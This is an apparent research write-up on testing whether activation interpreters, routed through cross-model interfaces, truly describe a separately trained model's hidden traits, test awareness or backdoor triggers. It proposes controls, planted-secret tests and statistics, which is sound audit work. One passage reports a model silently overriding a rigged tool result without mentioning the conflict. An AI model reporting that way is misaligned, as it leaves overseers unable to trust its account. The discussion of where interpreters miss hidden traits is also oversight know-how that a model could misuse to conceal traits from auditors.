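Other traits do seem to have shared directions. In the same study, a "sycophancy" direction from Llama, translated through the crosscoder's shared features, made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. The crosscoder had no single sycophancy feature that could explain this, since the closest feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the direction. Broad traits may transfer more easily than traits that result from one developer's training choices, but a few examples aren't enough to establish this.

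### What the bus's training implies

The same reasoning applies to the Universal Activation Bus. What follows is an analysis of its training losses, and nobody has tested it experimentally.

For the source models, the best output under cross-reconstruction is again a conditional mean. Self-reconstruction, however, rewards keeping all the information, and the source models' activations lose almost nothing when encoded into the shared space and decoded back. So $p$ probably reaches the shared space, but the other models' decoders learn to ignore it. A probe on the shared vectors could therefore detect $p$ even though an interpreter placed after one of those decoders never receives it.

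Whitening greatly increases the training penalty for failing to predict $q$. If $s$ and $q$ both have a variance of 1, the map that outputs $(s,0)$ has an FVE of 0.5 instead of 0.95. Whitening doesn't help preserve $p$, because $p$ still isn't part of the target.

The decoder of a model added later, such as the Qwen2.5-7B decoder that feeds the NLA, never trains on other models' vectors, so no loss constrains how it handles content like $p$ that is found only in those vectors. It might drop $p$ or turn it into something unrelated, which the interpreter would then describe.

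The two losses on the added model's encoder also conflict. The consensus it has to match contains nothing specific to the added model, but a good round trip depends on model-specific content. The encoder can satisfy both losses by writing $p$ at very low magnitude and letting its own decoder amplify it, which another model's decoder would not be trained to do.

Training an adapter on text doesn't avoid the problem. UAV's target answers come from the text, so its training doesn't reward the adapter for passing on $p$ either.

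### Running one model's activation in another

A translated activation may be close to the right one and still be unusable by the model that receives it. *One Adapter Pair per Model* tested this by joining the lower half of one model (the front model) to the upper half of another (the back model). Both models process the same text, the front model only up to its middle layer. The bus translates the front model's activation at the last token, and the result replaces the back model's own activation at that token. The back model keeps its own activations at all earlier tokens and predicts the next token.

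On 1,000 held-out texts for each pair of models, the combined model predicted the same token as the unmodified back model 72% to 88% of the time, while two unmodified models agreed only 59% to 67% of the time. When the back model was one of the four source models, its next-token loss changed by between −0.023 and +0.071 nats, so the translated activations were usable.

But agreement with the back model isn't evidence that the front model's own content got through, because a map that always output the back model's normal activation would score 100%. With Llama in front and Falcon3 behind, the combined model matched Falcon3 on 87.7% of texts and Llama on 60.3%. The two unmodified models disagreed on 39.5% of texts, so the combined model must have matched Falcon3 on at least 69% of those and Llama on at most 15%.

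The combined model also tended to give the back model's answer about its identity. The researchers had the models complete a sentence about which AI model they were. With Llama in front and Qwen3 behind, the combined model said it was Qwen. In the opposite order, it repeated Llama's claim that it was not an AI model, then called itself a language model. The bus may have replaced the front model's identity with the back model's, as the conditional-mean argument predicts. But the back model also had its own activations at the earlier tokens and its own upper layers, which could have been enough to produce its usual answer. Probing the translated activation for identity before the upper layers run would help separate these explanations.

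OLMo was much worse at using translated activations. As the back model, its loss rose by 0.273 to 0.381 nats, though it did about as well as the source models when it was in front. The paper links the higher loss to OLMo's width and its less accurate round trip, but OLMo's own round trip through the same narrow space barely raises its loss. Most of the extra loss seems to come from decoding other models' vectors, which OLMo's decoder never trained on. This is the best available evidence that decoders added later handle other models' vectors badly, and a reason to worry about Qwen2.5's decoder too.

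Researchers call these combinations stitched models, and similar experiments on image classifiers show that a successful one can be misleading. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. Even clustered random noise worked as the input. The bus is less open to this criticism because researchers didn't train it to make the combined models work.

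*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) identifies another limitation. Stitching shows whether the receiving model can use an activation, but it can hide differences in which inputs each model treats as equivalent. If the new model distinguishes two prompts that the original treats as the same, training gives the interface the same target for both, which encourages it to erase the distinction. The combined model could still predict the next token well.

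*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also criticises purely functional tests and examines matching the representations directly instead. But researchers train most of these interfaces by direct matching, which discards $p$ in the two-number example.

### Transferred steering vectors

Steering vectors provide more evidence that directions can keep their function in another model. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used a map between one layer of each model. According to *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, they judged the map by its effect on behaviour, for example by measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed when they replaced an activation with its mapped version. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*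 (2025) reports that vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 usually steered the 8B version much as its own vectors did.

Steering requires less of an interface than explanation does. Researchers map a single direction and add it to the receiving model's own activation, so everything else in that activation stays intact. To use another model's steering vector, the many-to-many method maps the activation into that model's activation space, steers it there, and maps only the resulting change back. An interpreter, by contrast, receives only the mapped activation, so its explanation is missing whatever the map lost.

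Even single directions don't always transfer. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and transferred vectors that make a model respond in a particular language. The transferred vectors worked fairly well on average, but results ranged from nearly as good as the receiving model's own vectors for some languages to hardly any effect for others. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better.

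This is what one would expect from training on average error, since a rare language contributes little to the average. The map can therefore lose content that both models represent, as well as content specific to one of them. The ridge penalty in the compatibility screen would add to the problem. Suppose a feature is active at one position in a thousand, with a strength of 1 on the normalized scale, and is independent of everything else. With $n$ matched positions and a penalty of $\lambda$, the fraction of the feature that gets through is

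$$\frac{n\,\text{var}}{n\,\text{var}+\lambda}=\frac{40{,}000\times0.001}{40{,}000\times0.001+100}\approx0.29$$

Some methods discard such features before fitting a map. To transfer steering directions from a smaller model to a larger one, *PRISM* (2026) keeps only the directions in which each model's activations vary most, then fits a ridge regression between them. In the two-number example, keeping one direction would remove $p$. The method also fits its map only on benign inputs, so anything a model represents only when reading a harmful request doesn't affect the map.

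Chen and colleagues also found that structural SAE features, such as one that activates on the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between two sizes of GPT-2. Features related to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Auditors mostly care about meaning, so an average over all features could hide the failures that matter to them.

### Good alignment without a usable activation

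*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) describes a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M that fitted well but whose output was of no use to the receiving model. The two models share a tokenizer and an architecture. When the activations were scaled to the same length, the mapped ones had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones, and the map explained 88% of the variance.

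They then tested the larger model on 396 questions that require combining several facts. The table shows how often its output contained the right answer.

| What the larger model received at layer 16 | Right answer in output |
|---|---|
| Its own activations, unchanged | 8.8% |
| Its own activations plus a small mapped vector | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations | 0.3% |
| Mapped activations, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
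| Mapped activations from a different question | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0.0% |

The small improvement from adding a mapped vector could easily be chance. But it is also weak evidence against transfer, because the larger model had already read the full question and its context, so the smaller model may have had nothing useful to add. Replacing the original context with text written by the smaller model didn't help either.

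The harm from replacing the activations is more informative. Part of it could have come from length, since the mapped vectors averaged 0.85 in length and the real ones 68.7. But correcting the length hardly helped, so the remaining error in direction must have been enough to stop the model from answering. Mapped activations from the right question did about as badly as those from a different one.

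The bus may have done better because its researchers replaced only the last token's activation and had the model predict only one more token. Zhang and Xin replaced activations throughout the prompt and had the model write up to 64 tokens, which gives small errors more chances to build up. They also studied only one pair of small models, at one depth, on a task the larger model was already bad at.

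A mapped activation can also contain information that the receiving model can't use. When Chen and colleagues mapped Gemma-2-2B's activations into Gemma-2-9B, the next-token loss was 3.28, worse than the normal loss of either the smaller model (2.52) or the larger one (2.36). Mapping the same activations back into the smaller model brought its loss to 2.53. The first map had therefore preserved the information, but the larger model's upper layers couldn't use it well. So a low loss after a round trip doesn't show that the receiving model, or an interpreter for it, can use the mapped activations.

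Neither result rules out reusing an interpreter. Interpreters rescale their inputs anyway, and they are trained to describe a single activation, not to continue a computation that depends on many activations. But a high cosine similarity or FVE is not enough to show an interface works.

### What to measure

Researchers should measure each of the following on the activations that reach the interpreter, because content preserved in a shared space can still be lost in decoding.

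- Input content. Retrieval should use texts on the same subject as the target, since random texts are too easy to tell apart. Probes that researchers trained on the original model's activations should also work on the mapped ones. Averages can hide failures here too: on the bus, a shared probe for social bias had an AUROC of 0.956 to 0.988 on the source models but only 0.853 on OLMo, although the average over nine properties was almost the same.
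- Model-specific content. Researchers can take two versions of the new model that differ in one known trait, run them on the same text and map both activations. They should divide the distance between the two by the typical distance between unrelated texts, before and after mapping. If the ratio falls to zero, as it would for $p$ in the first example, the interface has erased the trait. If it survives, its direction still has to be one that the interpreter can read. Training the same trait into the original model would give a direction to compare it with.
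- Low-variance directions. The FVE should be reported separately for groups of directions with high, medium and low variance in the original model. Rare content needs its own test, with enough examples to measure it, because it barely affects any average.
- Scale and confidence. A well-fitted linear map with an FVE of 0.4 produces activations whose spread around the mean is only about 63% of normal ($\sqrt{0.4}$). When the new model's activation gives the map little to go on, the output is close to the original model's mean. Researchers should record the distance from the mean before any rescaling, and check what the interpreter outputs for the mean itself. They should also find texts on which the two models differ in how sure they are of the next word, and test whose confidence the mapped activation reflects. A model can partly store confidence in directions that hardly affect which word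 comes next. Chen and colleagues found two features of this kind in GPT-2 that kept their main properties after mapping.
- Differences between similar inputs. Researchers can write pairs of texts that differ in one fact and check whether the mapped activations differ in the same way as the original model's real ones. Some pairs should be ones that the new model distinguishes and the original doesn't. Finding the right text is not enough: the many-to-many maps had an R@1 of 81% to 85% on 300 test prompts, but an average neighbour overlap (shared neighbours divided by all distinct ones) of only 0.41 to 0.43, equivalent to sharing about three of the five nearest texts.

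## Testing whether an explanation describes the new model

Measurements on the mapped activations can show that information about the new model reaches the interpreter, but not that the explanations include it. To test the explanations, researchers need a fact about the new model that the interpreter could get only from those activations. The published cross-model scores don't test for this, because an explanation that describes only the input text can score well.

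### What the published scores measure

*One Adapter Pair per Model* scores routed explanations by how well they reconstruct Qwen2.5's activation and how reliably they identify the text's dataset. If someone discarded Llama's activations and submitted the NLA's native explanations of the same texts instead, both scores would rise to the native level, even though the explanations would contain no information from Llama.

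The labels in the classification test are also properties of the text. The "refusal" dataset contains harmful and harmless prompts from the same collection, and an explanation counts as correct if the classifier recognises the kind of prompt, regardless of whether the model would refuse. Explanations for all six models scored 100% on "sycophancy", but this only shows that the prompts are easy to recognise, and isn't evidence that the interpreter found sycophancy in any of the models. When the researchers paired explanations with the wrong labels, accuracy fell to 0.7%. The explanations therefore depend on the input, but a summary of the text would pass this check too.

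UAV's test has the same limitation. Its reference answers come from the source passages, so they are the same whichever model UAV reads. If Llama and Gemma represent a passage differently, describing the difference doesn't raise UAV's score. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes the output as a readout of a representation, not a causal or mechanistic explanation.

On Llama's activations, the Llama-based interpreter did only slightly better than the Qwen-based one. It scored higher on 53.5% of the questions, and the 95% interval for its lead in ROUGE-L runs from 0.002 to 0.022. This small gap doesn't show whether the Qwen-based interpreter's explanations describe Llama either, because that interpreter could have missed everything specific to Llama and still scored as well.

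These scores are still useful for finding a broken interface, since one that loses the input text will probably lose everything else. But neither paper appears to include a test in which only the new model holds the information. The hidden-word tests of Bersia and Gaintseva plant information, but their oracles and target models come from the same weights, so the tests don't need an interface and can't show whether one works. The same is true of *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), where the oracle and target share all their weights except for two adapters.

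*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* finds that descriptions often reflect the interpreter's world knowledge more than the target model's. In controlled tests, interpreters could fail to report the target's knowledge when it differed from their own. This is another reason to expect trouble with separately trained models, since the knowledge of models from different developers will often differ.

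### Controls for other sources of the answer

An interpreter may answer a question about the new model correctly without using the model's activations. Each control below gives the interpreter, or another reader, a different input and keeps the question, the number of samples and the scoring the same. If a control scores as well as the routed activation, the result isn't evidence about the new model.

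| Control | Input | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched activation | The activation of a copy of the new model with a different trait, on the same text | The interpreter gives this answer for any fine-tuned copy |
| No activation | A vector of zeros and, separately, the original model's mean activation | The answer is a default or a guess from the question |
| Text only | The text itself, given to the strongest language model available | The text gives the trait away |
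| Original model | The original model's own activation on the same text | The explanation describes the original model |
| New model before the trait | Its activation on the same text, through the same interface | The answer comes from something the new model already had, or from an error in the interface |

The bus's mismatch control uses an activation from a different text, so it tests whether an explanation depends on the text. To test whether the explanation depends on the trait, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change the trait.

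Every control needs as many attempts as the real test. This matters most when one explanation out of 50 is enough to count as a positive result, as in the rule Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for awareness of a test. If a word appears by accident in 1% of an interpreter's explanations, it will appear in at least one of 50 independent explanations 39% of the time ($1-0.99^{50}$). A control with a single attempt would contain the word only 1% of the time, so the difference would look like a real effect.

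The researchers' study of language switching includes a good check on whether explanations are specific. In five transcripts, Opus 4.6 switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The researchers counted how often the explanations mentioned the language the model later used and how often they mentioned other foreign languages. The correct language appeared well before the switch, while mentions of the others stayed near zero. Researchers can do the same in a hidden-word test by counting how often the explanations for each copy mention other copies' words.

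Open descriptions are stronger evidence than answers to leading questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that when an oracle is asked whether a model represents the user as Russian, its answer can be a guess based on the question, whereas an NLA gets no such cue. It is therefore better to ask an oracle "What is the secret word?" than "Is the secret word 'moon'?"

### Planting a trait in the new model only

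The most informative test is to give the new model a trait that the original model and the interpreter lack, then look for that trait in the explanations, using prompts that don't reveal it. The Taboo models used to test interpreters on fine-tuned versions are easy to adapt for this.

Researchers first fit the interface to the new model as released. They then take a list of common nouns, remove any that the interpreter often produces by itself, and draw 20 at random. They fine-tune 20 copies of the new model, each to keep one of these words secret, and leave the original model, the interpreter and the interface unchanged.

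All 20 copies read the same texts, and the researchers record activations at the same positions in each, before the copy replies, since a reply may contain clues. Some texts should be neutral. Others should ask for the secret without hinting at it, because raw activations can fail to reveal a hidden word when the prompt is unrelated to it. The researchers then pass the activations through the interface, and a judge who doesn't know which copy produced them picks the word that the explanations best support.

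Using the same texts for all 20 copies makes the controls strict, because only the routed activations differ between copies. A reader who sees only the text can't tell the copies apart, so any one word that reader names is right for at most one copy. The same is true of the original model's explanation, the new model before fine-tuning, and the interpreter with no activation.

Tests should start with ordinary nouns, which are already in the interpreter's vocabulary, so that a failure can't result from missing words. Once that works, researchers can plant invented facts, such as the favourite food of a person who doesn't exist. An interpreter that succeeds with nouns may still fail with these, because interpreters can have trouble when the other model has learned something they haven't.

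The model used to fit the interface also matters. In a real audit, the new model may have had its trait from the beginning, and nobody may have a clean version. An interface fitted to such a model may learn to leave the trait out. Researchers should therefore also test a separate interface fitted to each fine-tuned copy. These results would be closer to what an auditor would get than results from an interface fitted to the clean model, which show what the method can do under good conditions.

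Researchers can run a pilot without fine-tuning by adding a known vector to the new model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this within one model. They computed the vector from the difference between a prompt stating that Opus 4.6 was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. On six evaluations, adding the vector made the NLA's explanations mention test awareness more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This happened even on multiple-choice exams where the model's output never expressed suspicion of a test.

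For a separately trained model, researchers would compute the vector from the new model's activations, add it before the layer they read, and check whether the routed explanations change in the same way. Varying the vector's strength would show how strong a signal must be to appear in the explanations. But this tests only one direction, and an added vector may be stronger or simpler than a trait the model has learned.

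### A worked example with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. Suppose the interpreter recovers 12 of the 20 hidden words through the interface, and each control recovers 1. The recovery rate is $\hat p = 12/20 = 60\%$. With so few words, the true rate could be quite different, and the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

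Here $n=20$ is the number of words and $z=1.96$ gives 95% confidence. The interval is 39% to 78% for the interface and 1% to 24% for a control.

If the judge were choosing among the 20 words at random, the chance of getting 12 or more right would be less than one in a billion. So the explanations would almost certainly contain information specific to each copy. The method's success rate would be much less certain, because a true rate of 40% or 75% would also fit the data.

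Interpreting more activations wouldn't narrow the interval much. All the explanations from one copy, even a thousand of them, concern the same word and the same fine-tuning run, so the sample size for a claim about hidden words is still 20. The result also wouldn't show that the interpreter can find a bias or a hidden goal, which the new model might represent differently from a word.

### When the interpreter finds nothing

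Suppose the interface also recovers only 1 word. The interval is then 1% to 24%, so the test hasn't ruled out a method that recovers nearly a quarter of the secrets. Even if the interface recovered none, the interval would extend to 16%.

If the explanation omits the planted word, the new model may not represent the word at that layer, the interface may have removed it, or the interpreter may have received it but not reported it. To separate these causes, researchers can train one probe to read the word from the new model's activations and another to read it from the mapped activations. They can also plant the same words in the original model and check whether the interpreter reports them without an interface.

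| Probe on the new model | Probe after mapping | Interpreter on the original model with the same word | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Any result | The word isn't readable at this layer or on these prompts |
| Succeeds | Fails | Any result | The interface removes the word |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The interpreter can't report this kind of content |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The word arrives in a form the interpreter doesn't recognise |

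Fine-tuning leaves other traces in a model besides the secret word, so a probe may be able to tell the 20 copies apart without detecting the word. Researchers should train several copies for each word, each on different data, and test the probe on copies it wasn't trained on.

The interpreter may also miss something that is plainly present, as some of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some content can't be put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs). Other interpretability methods might still detect the trigger. So if the interpreter doesn't report a trait, an auditor shouldn't conclude that the new model lacks it unless the same method has found that kind of trait in similar models.

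### Returning the reconstructed activation to the new model

A hidden-word test covers only what researchers thought to plant. A broader test is to turn the explanation back into an activation of the new model and see whether the new model still makes the same predictions. Let $T$ be the map from the new model's activation space to the original's, and $B$ the map in the opposite direction. With the verbalizer $AV$ and the reconstructor $AR$, the returned activation is

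$$\hat h_{\text{new}}=B\big(AR(AV(T(h_{\text{new}})))\big)$$

On the bus, $T$ is the new model's encoder followed by the original's decoder, and $B$ is the original's encoder followed by the new model's decoder. The reconstructor learns only the direction of an activation, so researchers must rescale its output to a typical length before applying $B$. They then replace the new model's activation with $\hat h_{\text{new}}$ and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. UAV and activation oracles have no reconstructor, so this test would require training one first.

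The size of the change means little without comparisons. Researchers should also replace the activation with each of the following:

- the output of the interface alone, $B(T(h_{\text{new}}))$, with no explanation in between
- a reconstruction from the explanation of a different text
- a reconstruction from a summary written by a language model that saw only the text
- a reconstruction from the original model's native explanation of the same text

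If the summary restores the new model's predictions as well as the routed explanation does, there is no evidence that the explanation adds anything about the new model.

The interface itself can cause some of the damage. *One Adapter Pair per Model* measured a simpler round trip, in which each model's activation went into the shared space and straight back without becoming text. The source models then predicted the same next token as before 96.6% to 97.8% of the time, and OLMo did so 92.4% of the time.

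A trait planted by fine-tuning, such as hinting at a secret word, may hardly affect the next word of an ordinary text. Researchers who planted the trait can run a better test by inserting the activation reconstructed from the explanation into the new model as it was before fine-tuning. If that model starts hinting at the secret word, the information must have come through the explanation, because nothing else in the model would make it favour that word. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the earlier model might not use the activation as the fine-tuned copy does.

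Even a perfect round trip doesn't prove the explanation is true. In the two-number example, the second number represents caution in the original model but suspicion that it is being tested in the new one. If the interface copies this number unchanged, the interpreter describes the new model as cautious, the reconstructor turns "cautious" back into the same number, and the interface returns it to the new model. The new model's predictions don't change, even though the explanation is false.

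Paraphrasing the explanation before reconstruction can reveal a private code, but it would not expose this error, because "careful" would lead to nearly the same number as "cautious".

### Editing an explanation to steer the new model

Researchers can also change a claim in an explanation and see whether the new model's behaviour changes accordingly. This extends the experiment in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered a rhyme. If $z$ is the routed explanation and $z'$ the edited one, the steering direction for the new model is

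$$\Delta=B(AR(z'))-B(AR(z))$$

Researchers scale $\Delta$ as in the rhyme experiment and add it to the new model's own activation, which usually does less damage than replacing the activation.

The procedure that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for the belief about rewards is a good one to follow. They averaged the edit directions from five explanations of the same activation, repeated the whole experiment ten times with new explanations, and checked that the model still answered with a number. Such a check is necessary because edits can make the output incoherent. In the rhyme experiment, this kept the share of completions ending in "mouse" or "house" below 80%, even at the best edit strengths.

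A successful edit shows that the reconstructor and the interface can produce a direction that affects the new model as intended. It doesn't show that the original explanation was true, since the direction might have the same effect whatever the model had represented. Researchers should check for this by making the same edit in an explanation invented without using the model's activation. If the edit works equally well there, its success is little evidence that the original explanation was true.

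Removing a claim from an explanation is more informative if researchers compare models with and without the trait. When a copy of the model hides the word "moon", deleting the references to "moon" from its explanation should weaken its hints about the moon. The activation direction corresponding to that deletion should affect the hints of a copy that hides "gold" much less.

The predicted change also has to distinguish the explanation from competing ones. In the two-number example, editing "cautious" to "bold" would lower the new model's suspicion that it is being tested. The model might then give bolder answers, as the false explanation predicts. Asking the model whether it is being tested would be more useful, because only a change in suspicion should affect that answer much.

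A failed edit is weak evidence against an explanation, because the interface may have lost the edited content on the way back.

Researchers can check some claims without sending anything back through the interface. When the NLA suggested that Opus 4.6 took a user to be Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian, so "vodka" had not caused it to switch languages.

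In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much different features contribute to an output, then showed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 beforehand, and that this answer influenced its reply more than the tool's result did.

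The same approach would work well for a routed explanation, which an auditor can treat as a hypothesis and test by changing the prompt or using tools built on the new model itself. These tests don't depend on the interface, so an error in the interface can't make a false explanation look true. But the tests work only for claims that predict something measurable.

### Reporting the results

Researchers should report a rate for each kind of planted trait, in addition to the separate rates for themes, entities and details, because scores can differ a lot even between similar tasks. Within Wikipedia passages, UAV's BERTScore on Qwen3-4B's activations ranged from 0.475 for questions about people to 0.282 for the miscellaneous category.

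Each of these rates needs to be reported alongside the native rate. For planted traits, the native rate is measured on the original model after it has been taught the same hidden words.

Small tests can't make this comparison precisely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the interpreter finds 15 of 20 words natively and 12 of 20 through the interface. The interface may have lost some words, but a gap this small could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 75% and 60%, researchers would need about 150 words in each condition. They would need fewer if they used the same words in both conditions and some words were easier to find than others.

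People should check a sample of the automated grader's decisions. Two of the NLA researchers graded 186 explanations by hand for whether they suggested that the model thought it was being tested, and their automated grader agreed with them 97% of the time. The difficult cases were explanations that described a task's format without suggesting that the model thought it was a test. A grader for routed explanations will face similar cases. Its input shouldn't reveal which model or control produced the explanation.

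Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a 20% rate of test awareness in their NLA's explanations doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend using such rates to compare conditions. Comparing rates across models requires even more care, because two interfaces may pass on the same content at different strengths, and a higher rate for one model could mean only that its interface works better.

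### Retesting after an update

The test results apply only to the version of the new model, the interface and the interpreter that researchers tested. When a developer updates the model, its activations may change, and the old interface may no longer translate them correctly. Researchers should then repeat the controls and the hidden-word test with new words, so that nobody can have adjusted the interface to suit them. They also need to fine-tune copies of the updated model, because the old copies show only how well the method works on the old version.

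Refitting the interface after an update can remove the update's effects from the explanations. Researchers should first run the old interface on both versions and compare the explanations, then fit a new interface and compare again. A difference that appears only with the old interface could be a real change that refitting removed or an error caused by the outdated interface. Planting a known trait in the updated model and reading it through both interfaces would help show which is more likely.
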